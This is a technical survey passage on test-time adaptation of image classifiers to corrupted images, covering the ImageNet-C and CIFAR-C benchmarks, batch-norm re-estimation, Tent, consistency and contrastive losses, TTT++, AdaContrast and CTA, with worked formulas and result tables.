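# Test-time adaptation to corrupted images with consistency losses across augmented views

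## Corrupted images and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation methods update a trained image classifier after deployment, using only the images that arrive for classification. These images have no labels, so the methods need another training signal. Consistency methods use the fact that a cropped, flipped or recoloured photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They make several versions, or views, of one test image (the original counts as a view too), run the classifier on each, and change its weights so that the outputs agree more closely. Some methods compare the class probabilities at the end of the network, while others compare features, the vector of activations at a layer inside it.

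Test-time adaptation is usually tested on images corrupted by noise, blur, fog, heavy JPEG compression or other degradations that don't change what the picture shows. The source model, which is the trained classifier before any adaptation, can lose half its accuracy on such images.

### Why clean accuracy does not carry over

A network can score well on clean photographs using cues that people would never notice, and corruption often destroys those cues. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When only the finest detail was left, the models still classified about half of the pictures correctly, though the pictures looked almost blank to people. When only coarse blobs of colour were left, they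 classified over 30% correctly. Such patterns predict the class well as long as test photographs resemble training photographs, and ordinary training does not favour cues that survive corruption. Yin and colleagues offer this as the simplest explanation for why models lose accuracy on corrupted images, but add that the problem is far from fully understood.

Noise obscures fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and low contrast mostly alter the coarse structure. Adding noise to the training images therefore improves accuracy on noise and many blurs but reduces it on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues also trained on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

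*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared human observers with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of image degradation and found that the humans were more robust on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but generalised very badly to others, even from salt-and-pepper noise to uniform white noise. A developer who prepares a network during training therefore has to guess the corruption in advance. Test-time adaptation avoids this guess by updating the network on the corrupted images themselves.

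### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test sets. They applied fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

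Each of the fifteen corruptions comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation set, together called ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from the 10,000 test images each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the fifteen test corruptions and supplied four extra ones for tuning.

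Papers on the CIFAR sets mostly report plain error, often at severity 5 only. On ImageNet-C many report mean corruption error (mCE), which corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. It divides a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and then averages:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

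Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong answers on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and the result is multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used for most ImageNet-C results, scores 76.7 overall. It scores 57 on brightness, meaning it makes a little over half as many mistakes as AlexNet, and 89 on glass blur. Its error on clean images is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, so although years of better architectures had raised accuracy, corruption still added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet.

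An mCE of 76.7 is different from an error rate of 76.7%. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ResNet-50's plain accuracy over all corruptions and severities is 39.2%, an error of 60.8%. At severity 5 alone, the error is 82.0%, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out that small differences in image processing also make such figures harder to interpret.

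### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The first baseline involves no loss at all. Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. After deployment, the layer uses stored averages from the training set. Corrupted images produce activations with different means and variances, so the stored values no longer centre and standardise them. Every later layer then receives inputs on a different scale from those it was trained on.

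The fix is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the test images, which requires no labels or gradients. Schneider and colleagues found that this lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and improves 25 standard architectures, typically by about ten points. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same step at about the same time. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that statistics from only a few images, such as 32, raise ResNet-50's ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

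With very small batches the new estimates become too noisy to use alone. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ says how many images' worth of trust the stored values get. With $N=16$ and a single test image, the stored mean keeps 16/17 of the weight, and mCE still falls to 71.4. Without the stored values, it takes about eight images to beat the unadapted network.

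The method has limits. A network without batch normalisation has no such statistics to replace, which rules out most transformers. And the benefit vanished for networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images: one went from 51.7 to 51.6 mCE, and a larger one got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. (Statistics matching, a related idea, works in the opposite direction and trains the network until test features have the stored clean mean and variance.)

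### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a gradient step. Their loss is the entropy of the model's own predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. A two-class prediction of (0.6, 0.4) has entropy 0.67; (0.95, 0.05) has 0.20. The case for lowering entropy is empirical. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, low-entropy predictions are more often right, and entropy rises as the corruption gets worse.

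For each incoming batch, Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The step comes after the predictions, so it benefits the next batch. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the adapted model never beat the unadapted one. Tent also needs a batch because, on a single image, it could trivially reach zero entropy by moving all the probability to whichever class already leads.

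Wang and colleagues report that error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 falls from 40.8% to 17.3% with new statistics alone and to 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C at the same severity, it falls from 67.2% to 42.6% with new statistics alone and to 37.3% with Tent. On ImageNet-C, error averaged over all severities is 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" also reports how adaptation changes the network's features. Re-estimating the normalization statistics on the test images moves the features of noisy images back towards those of clean images. Tent instead moves them closer to the features of a network adapted with the true labels. So a loss computed only from predictions still changes the features, and this change can be useful even if it doesn't restore the features of clean images.

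Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reran both baselines on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. At severity 5, the unadapted network classified 56.49% of images correctly. New normalization statistics raised this to 79.56%, and Tent reached 81.42%. The statistics therefore account for 23 of the almost 25 points gained with Tent. Most of a new method's improvement over the source model may likewise come from this step, which involves no learning, so the comparison with these two baselines is more informative.

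Adaptation can also lower accuracy. In the same study, Tent was less accurate than the source model on 6 of the 75 conditions, and adapting the statistics alone was less accurate on 7. All were mild corruptions, such as slight brightening, on which the source model already had at least 90% accuracy. The losses are small (Tent lost 1.14 points on the mildest brightness change), but most of the images a deployed classifier receives may well be nearly clean.

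### The consistency loss, on predictions and on features

Tent looks at one version of each image. A consistency loss looks at two. Let $p$ and $q$ be the class probabilities for two views of the same image. Prediction consistency penalises the difference between them, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

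Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, the original image gives $p=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and a cropped copy gives $q=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Then

$$L_{\text{pred}} = 0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.236 - 0.081 - 0.069 \approx 0.085$$

The model predicts "cat" for both views, but the loss is positive because the probabilities differ. Swapping the views changes the loss to 0.092, so some methods add the losses from both directions. Many papers replace KL with cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$. If the method treats $p$ as a fixed target, this entropy is constant and the two losses have the same gradient. Otherwise, minimizing cross-entropy also pushes the model toward confident predictions, as Tent does.

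Feature alignment across views applies the same idea earlier in the network. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the feature vectors of the two views. The two common choices are squared distance and cosine distance:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \|z_1 - z_2\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{cos}} = 1 - \frac{z_1\cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

For $z_1=(1,2)$ and $z_2=(2,1)$, the squared distance is $1+1=2$ and the cosine distance is $1-4/5=0.2$. For $z_1=(1,2)$ and $z_2=(2,4)$, the squared distance is 5 but the cosine distance is 0, because the vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length. If both vectors are scaled to length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so choosing between them only changes the scale of the loss.

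If the features come from the last layer before the classifier, a squared distance of zero between two views guarantees identical predictions. Views whose features differ in directions the classifier ignores can also get the same probabilities. Aligning features by squared distance is therefore stricter than matching predictions, and it penalizes differences that may not affect the prediction. A cosine distance of zero still allows the feature vectors to differ in length, and a longer vector usually means a more confident prediction.

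### Why a constant output is a perfect solution

If a model ignores its input and returns the same probabilities $c$ for every image, then $p=q=c$ for any two views and $\text{KL}(c\,\|\,c)=0$. Likewise, if a model's features are constant and non-zero, the squared distance and cosine distance between views are both zero. None of these losses can be negative, so such a model attains the global minimum, even though it would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Entropy has the same defect, because a model that puts all its probability on "cat" for every image has zero entropy.

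Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that training can reach the solution where every image gets the same features. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, without labels, to give similar features to two views of each image. A stop-gradient treated one view's output as a fixed target, while the other view's output passed through a small extra network, the predictor. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the features became constant, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

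Stop-gradient alone was not enough, though. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. In a symmetric loss, each view takes a turn as the target, and the gradients from the two terms add up to half the gradient without stop-gradient, so training leads to the same result.

Test-time adaptation starts from a trained classifier and takes small steps, so collapse is usually slower than in those experiments, but the loss itself does not prevent it. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) minimises the entropy of the average prediction over many views of one image and then restores the original weights. In preliminary runs without that reset, the model tended to end up predicting one label with maximal confidence for every input.

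Every method therefore adds at least one safeguard: a stop-gradient on one view, negative examples (other images, whose features a contrastive loss pushes away), a teacher (a second, usually slowly updated copy of the model that supplies the targets), resets to the source weights, or a small set of trainable parameters. Training fewer parameters leaves fewer ways to reach a constant model but doesn't rule one out. Setting every $\gamma$ to zero makes each normalisation layer output its $\beta$ whatever the image, so Tent can still produce a constant model even though it trains only 1% of the parameters.

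### Three protocols

Resets do more than prevent collapse. They also determine what an experiment measures, and the literature uses three main arrangements.

- **Reset after each image.** The model adapts to one image, classifies it, and returns to the source weights. Nothing carries over.
- **One corruption at a time.** The model starts from the source weights, adapts through all the images of one corruption at one severity, and then returns to the source weights.
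- **Continual stream.** The fifteen corruptions follow one another, normally at severity 5, with no reset and no signal that the corruption has changed. Maharana and colleagues give the usual length as 10,000 images per corruption on the CIFAR sets and 5,000 on ImageNet-C. Some papers repeat the whole sequence ten times.

Papers use these names inconsistently. In Zhang and colleagues' Tent comparisons, "episodic" means a reset after every batch, but in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) it means a reset at each new corruption.

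Results for Tent on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 show how much the arrangement matters. The figures are errors in per cent.

| Source of the figures | Network | Protocol | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-26 | One corruption at a time, predictions after adaptation | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | WideResNet-28 | One corruption at a time, predictions during adaptation | 43.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
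| Maharana and colleagues | WideResNet-28 | Continual stream | 43.5 | 20.4 | 20.7 |

The last two rows match to the decimal in every column except the last. New statistics carry nothing from one batch to the next, so the protocol cannot affect them. Tent's learned scales and shifts do carry over, from noise into blur and from blur into snow, and Tent no longer outperforms the new statistics on the continual stream. Separate implementations may explain part of the difference, but the matching columns suggest that the protocol explains most of it.

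Tent's performance also depends on how long it adapts. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent without resets for 256 batches and saw no decline. Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the fifteen corruptions. Ten rounds are 1.5 million images, or 7,500 batches of the usual 200, so the two findings are compatible.

On ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues ran Tent on one ResNet-50 in two ways. Tent reached 54.4 mCE when it adapted continuously and 64.7 when it was reset after every batch of 64. The choice of source model can matter more than either form of adaptation. A ResNet-50 trained with heavier image augmentation scored 53.6 without adaptation, slightly better than Tent on the plain network. Comparing improvements instead of scores doesn't remove this dependence on the source model, since continuous Tent lowered mCE by 22.3 points on the plain network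 and by 10.1 on the one trained with heavier augmentation.

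## Contrastive alignment of features: TTT++, AdaContrast and CTA

A contrastive loss compares the views of one image with each other and with other images, so the network can't minimise it by producing the same output for every image. Contrastive losses entered test-time adaptation as an improvement on test-time training, an earlier method that adapts the network on a second task that needs no human labels.

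### Test-time training with rotation

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation as the second task. They turned training images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle as well as the class. The two tasks share the early layers, which compute the features, and then split into a class branch and an angle branch. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

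$$l_m(x, y;\,\theta_e,\theta_m) + l_s(x;\,\theta_e,\theta_s)$$

Here $l_m$ is the main classification loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and $l_s$ is the rotation loss. The shared layers have weights $\theta_e$, and the two branches have weights $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$.

The angle by which a test image is rotated serves as its label, so training can continue on $l_s$ alone after deployment. For each test image, Sun and colleagues take ten gradient steps on the shared layers, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of that image. They then classify the image with the updated shared layers and the original class branch, and restore the source weights. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next image.

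On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, a ResNet-26 trained only to classify gets 34.6% of images wrong on average. Adding the rotation task during training lowers this to 33.3% before any adaptation. Adapting for ten steps on each image and then resetting the model lowers it to 31.0%. The online version reaches 20.4%, so most of the gain comes from carrying updates over from one image to the next. The pattern is more extreme on ImageNet-C, where a ResNet-18's accuracy on Gaussian noise rises from 1.3% to 3.1% with resets and to 26.3% online. On glass blur, however, accuracy starts at 6.6% and neither version raises it by more than 0.2 points.

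These networks use group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, because a batch of copies of one picture gives poor batch statistics. The online version did not work at all with batch normalisation.

### When the auxiliary task helps

Nothing guarantees that getting better at rotation makes a network better at classification. One gradient step on the rotation loss changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla l_s$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the classification loss becomes

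$$l_m(\theta') \approx l_m(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla l_m\cdot\nabla l_s$$

The classification loss falls when the classification and rotation gradients have a positive dot product, meaning they point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the classification gradient, which requires the label to compute, is $(1, 2)$. If the rotation gradient is $(2, 1)$, the dot product is 4 and the step reduces the classification loss. If the rotation gradient is $(-2, 0.5)$, the dot product is $-1$ and the step increases it.

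Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. If the curvature of $l_m$ is at most $\beta$, neither gradient is longer than $G$, and the dot product exceeds some $\epsilon>0$, then a step of size $\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ always lowers the classification loss. They also measured the dot product on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, because the losses of deep networks aren't convex. Its correlation with the improvement in error was 0.93 for the version with resets and 0.89 for the online version. These results strongly support the claim, but measuring the dot product requires labels, so a deployed system can't use it to decide whether to adapt.

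A test on video frames suggests what makes an auxiliary task bad. Adaptation raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. Most of the airplane frames that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, which made the task too easy because they reveal the rotation angle without any need to recognise the object. In other frames the task was impossible, because an airplane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up.

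### The contrastive loss

Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, replaced rotation with contrastive learning. They make two views of each of the $B$ images in a batch, and the network maps every view to a vector $h$. For any one view, the batch then contains $2B-1$ others, exactly one of which comes from the same image. The loss treats finding that one as a classification problem. It scores each candidate by cosine similarity, divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and takes the cross-entropy of the right answer. For view $i$ with partner $j$:

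$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

Suppose a view has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.0 to views of two other images, with $\tau=0.5$. The exponentials are $e^{1.6}\approx4.95$, $e^{0.4}\approx1.49$ and $e^0=1$, so

$$L = -\log\frac{4.95}{4.95+1.49+1} \approx -\log 0.665 \approx 0.41$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the partner's similarity is $-(1-p_j)/\tau$, where $p_j$ is the partner's probability. For another image with probability $p_k$, the derivative is $p_k/\tau$. In the example, the derivatives are $-0.67$ for the partner and $0.40$ and $0.27$ for the other two images. A gradient step therefore pulls the partner closer and pushes the other two away, with a stronger push on the more similar one. Lowering the temperature increases this difference. At $\tau=0.1$, the image with similarity 0.2 receives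 88% of the push instead of 60%.

If every image had the same features, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss in the example would be $\log 3\approx1.10$, well above 0.41. With 256 images in the batch it would be $\log 511\approx6.2$. Including the other images in the loss therefore prevents constant features.

The same mechanism makes the loss useless on a single image. If the batch contains only two views of one image, the fraction is always 1, so the loss is zero whatever the features are. *TTAPS* (2022) avoids the need for other images by matching views to cluster centres that the network learned during training.

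### TTT++

Liu and colleagues also investigated how test-time training fails. In their toy experiment, the points form two interlocking crescents. The main task is to predict which crescent a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to predict which side of a line between the crescents it lies on. A small network learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. They then rotated and shifted all the points, in 150 set-ups. Ordinary test-time training worked under mild shifts but quickly got worse as the shifts grew. In one case with a large shift, it moved the decision boundary further from the correct position, while TTT++ raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

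They argue that a large shift moves the test features into a region that the class branch was not trained on. Updates on the auxiliary loss can make the auxiliary labels easy to separate there without moving the features back to where the class branch can classify them correctly.

They analyse an extreme case in which adaptation has gone on so long that the features contain nothing about the class $m$ beyond what the auxiliary label $s$ implies. If both tasks were solved perfectly in training and the feature distributions match again at test time, accuracy becomes

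$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_m P(m\,|\,s)^2$$

With two classes, if each auxiliary label goes with one class 90% of the time, this is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. At 70%, it is 0.58. A second result gives a lower bound on accuracy without assuming that the features have lost the extra information. The bound is 0.80 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, and it reaches zero when the most likely class has a probability of 50%.

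The rotation angle is random and unrelated to the class, so with ten equally common classes the formula gives $10\times0.1^2=10\%$, which is chance. Rotation training still helps in practice, presumably because a few small steps stay far from that extreme. The formula doesn't directly cover contrastive learning, which has no fixed set of auxiliary labels shared by training and test images. Liu and colleagues instead justify contrastive learning empirically. The features it learns transfer well to classification, which suggests that the two tasks are closely related.

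TTT++ combines the contrastive loss with statistics matching, to keep the features within reach of the class branch. Before deployment it stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features. During adaptation it adds a penalty on the distance to the test values $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$:

$$L_f = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \|\Sigma-\Sigma'\|_F^2$$

The last term sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices. TTT++ applies the penalty both to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and to the 128 outputs of the contrastive branch.

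Estimating these statistics requires several images per class, so TTT++ can keep a queue of features from recent batches. On foggy CIFAR-100-C images, matching with batches of 64 gives an error of 40.3%. A queue of sixteen such batches lowers the error to 36.0%, slightly below the 37.0% obtained with single batches of 256.

On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Liu and colleagues report errors of 29.1% without adaptation, 15.7% with new normalisation statistics, 14.3% with rotation and 12.6% with Tent. Statistics matching alone reaches 11.9%, the contrastive loss alone 10.7%, and the two together 9.8%. On CIFAR-100-C, the contrastive loss alone does slightly worse than Tent (36.9% against 36.3%), and the full method reaches 34.1%.

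All of this assumes that the method can go through the test images several times before classifying them. Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, separated the effect of repeated passes from that of special training. Their version of TTT++ for networks without special training drops the contrastive branch and keeps only statistics matching. The figures are error rates in per cent at severity 5.

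| Dataset | Passes | Tent | Statistics matching only | Full TTT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | One | 14.3 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Several | 12.6 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | One | 40.7 | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Several | 36.3 | 37.1 | 34.1 |

In a single pass over CIFAR-10-C, the contrastive branch improves results by only 0.7 points, and the lead over Tent shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.3. On CIFAR-100-C, the branch helps more in one pass than in several. But "one pass" is a loose term here, because Su and colleagues let every method keep the latest 4,096 images and train on them repeatedly. In *CAFA*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran TTT++ online with batches of 200 and found almost no advantage over Tent. TTT++ had an error of 13.5% against Tent's 14.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and 39.6% against 39.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

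### AdaContrast

TTT++ needs a network already trained on the contrastive task. AdaContrast, introduced in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), removes this requirement. It starts from an ordinary classifier and adds the contrastive loss only at test time, together with pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels.

Pseudo-labels are risky on their own. Su and colleagues tried a simple version on ImageNet-C, in which a confident prediction on a mildly altered view becomes the label for a heavily altered one. On Gaussian noise at severity 5 the error was 88.8%, worse than the 83.3% from new normalisation statistics alone. AdaContrast therefore tries to correct the labels before it trains on them. For each test image it does the following:

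1. It makes one weak view, meaning a lightly altered copy, and computes its features.
2. It searches a queue of earlier test images for those with the most similar features, and averages their class probabilities. The likeliest class becomes the pseudo-label. Chen and colleagues use 11 neighbours in their main experiments.
3. It makes two strong views, which are heavily altered copies. The model computes features for one, and a slowly updated teacher computes features for the other.
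4. It applies the contrastive loss to these two feature vectors, with the teacher's features of earlier images as the ones to push away. It leaves out earlier images that have the same pseudo-label.
5. It trains the model to predict the pseudo-label on a strong view. A further term rewards variety in the average prediction, to discourage the model from giving every image the same class.

The vote in step 2 can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the model predicts "cat" for a noisy image of a dog, and the image's three nearest neighbours have probabilities for "dog" of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, so the pseudo-label is "dog".

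Step 4 deals with a conflict between the contrastive loss and classification. The ordinary loss pushes an image away from all others in the batch, including those of the same class, which number about 25 in a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images. AdaContrast drops the images that share the given image's pseudo-label, so the loss pushes apart only images that seem to belong to different classes. If the image with similarity 0.2 in the earlier example has the same pseudo-label, dropping it lowers the loss from 0.41 to $-\log(4.95/5.95)\approx0.18$.

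Chen and colleagues tested AdaContrast on changes of image style instead of corruptions. Their most informative experiment used VisDA-C, where a model trained on computer-rendered objects must classify real ones into 12 classes. They added the method's components one at a time and ran each combination at the normal learning rate and at ten times that rate.

| Components | Accuracy, normal rate | Accuracy, ten times the rate |
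|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Simple pseudo-labels | 55.0 | 44.5 |
| With neighbour voting | 86.5 | 9.9 |
| With contrastive loss | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| With the training in step 5 | 86.8 | 86.6 |

At the normal learning rate, voting accounts for nearly the whole gain, and the contrastive loss lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. At the higher rate, voting alone ends up near chance, and adding the contrastive loss prevents this. On this dataset, the contrastive loss therefore helps mainly with stability, which matters because nobody can tune the learning rate on unlabeled test images. The training loss did not reveal the failure, since the model was fitting its wrong labels well. Leaving out same-class images added 2.1 points at the normal rate and 2.8 at the higher one. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings, the contrastive loss did raise accuracy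 at the normal rate, from 64.7% to 67.9%.

Despite this stability, AdaContrast is not especially accurate on corrupted images. *PALM* (2024) reports that its mean error on a continual stream of ImageNet-C at severity 5 is 65.5%, with errors ranging from 38.4% on the easiest corruption to 82.9% on the hardest. This mean is far better than the unadapted ResNet-50's 82.0% but about three points worse than Tent's. AdaContrast made 15 passes over the data in its main experiments but makes only one here, which may explain part of the result.

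### CTA

In TTT++ the two tasks share features, and their gradients can conflict. Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this conflict before deployment with *CTA* (Cross-Task Alignment), which prepares the model in two stages, both on the clean training data.

In the first stage, two separate networks of the same design learn one task each. One is an ordinary classifier, with an encoder $f$ that computes features and a final layer $h$ that maps them to classes. The other is an encoder $g$ followed by a linear layer $\pi$, trained with the contrastive loss alone. Both start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

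In the second stage, Barbeau and colleagues freeze the classifier and train $\pi$ and $g$ to reproduce its features. The loss has the contrastive form again, but the partner of a view is now the frozen encoder's feature vector for the same image:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\hat h_i, w_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{s\neq\hat h_i}\exp(\text{sim}(\hat h_i, s)/\tau)} + \text{the same term for the second view}$$

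Here $\hat h_i=\pi(g(\hat x_i))$ for the first view $\hat x_i$ of image $i$, and $w_i$ is the frozen encoder's output. The sum in the denominator runs over the frozen outputs and the other views' vectors in the batch.

After this stage the frozen layer $h$ can use the features of the self-supervised encoder, so the deployed model is $h(\pi(g(x)))$ and the original encoder $f$ is no longer needed. At test time CTA applies the ordinary contrastive loss to two views of each test image, updating every parameter of $g$ and $\pi$ while keeping $h$ fixed. Barbeau and colleagues use batches of 128, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and about 20 rounds of adaptation on each batch.

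The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5. TinyImageNet-C is a corrupted set of small images in 200 classes.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: unadapted | TTT++ | CTA | CIFAR-100-C: unadapted | CTA | TinyImageNet-C: unadapted | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 26.9 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 14.9 | 55.2 | 6.9 | 29.7 |
| Shot noise | 32.4 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 18.3 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 34.4 |
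| Impulse noise | 15.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 9.0 | 41.6 | 3.9 | 22.5 |
| Defocus blur | 90.9 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| Glass blur | 57.2 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 24.6 | 46.3 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| Motion blur | 75.0 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 60.7 | 70.5 | 35.3 | 52.2 |
| Zoom blur | 92.4 | 88.9 | 94.8 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 35.1 | 49.3 |
| Snow | 79.7 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 50.5 | 65.3 | 32.4 | 44.7 |
| Frost | 75.0 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 45.4 | 66.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 |
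| Fog | 73.0 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 40.1 | 66.5 | 14.9 | 41.1 |
| Brightness | 91.0 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 33.9 | 55.5 |
| Contrast | 53.4 | 86.6 | 94.7 | 22.9 | 75.6 | 2.7 | 19.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 80.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 41.0 | 50.9 |
| Pixelation | 69.6 | 82.5 | 90.5 | 40.5 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | 66.0 | 81.5 | 87.4 | 42.9 | 64.0 | 25.5 | 41.8 |

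CTA beats the unadapted classifier on every corruption in all three datasets. TTT++ scores below that classifier on four of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and elastic distortion). CTA's scores also vary much less between runs (by 0.08 points on Gaussian noise, against 5.05 for TTT++). ReC-TTT, which adapts by reconstructing features across several encoders, has lower averages than CTA (60.7% on CIFAR-100-C and 37.5% on TinyImageNet-C) but does better on all three kinds of noise in TinyImageNet-C.

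Part of CTA's gain comes before adaptation. The aligned encoder already classifies 71.7% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, 5.7 points more than the ordinary classifier, and its accuracy on clean images is 1.1 points higher. On TinyImageNet-C, alignment lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. Barbeau and colleagues suggest that self-supervised features rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. They stress that the deployed encoder never trains on the classification loss, although label information reaches it through the features it learns to copy.

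That leaves 15.7 points on CIFAR-10-C for the adaptation itself. It is unclear how many of them come from the contrastive loss, since the comparison covers only an unadapted network and other test-time training methods. It omits a baseline that updates only the normalisation statistics, which roughly halved the error in Liu and colleagues' experiments. CTA's lead over TTT++ is also uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' own run, also with a ResNet-50, TTT++ reached 90.2% accuracy (9.8% error), compared with CTA's 87.4%. The source models and batch sizes differ, so neither ranking is conclusive.

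There is better evidence that alignment itself helps. When Barbeau and colleagues skipped it and trained a classifier on top of the frozen contrastive encoder, accuracy after adaptation was 82.9%, 4.5 points lower than with alignment. They also compared CTA with a network that shares its features between the two tasks, as TTT++ does, and measured how far the class averages of the features lay from those the classifier had learned. Over 20 rounds of adaptation, this distance grew from 83.0 to 107.5 in the shared network but shrank slightly in CTA, from 192.1 to 190.4. Alignment therefore seems to stop the drift, but there is little sign that adaptation moves the features back toward the learned averages. By another measure, CTA's output features became slightly less well separated by class.

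### What special training, large batches and repeated passes cost

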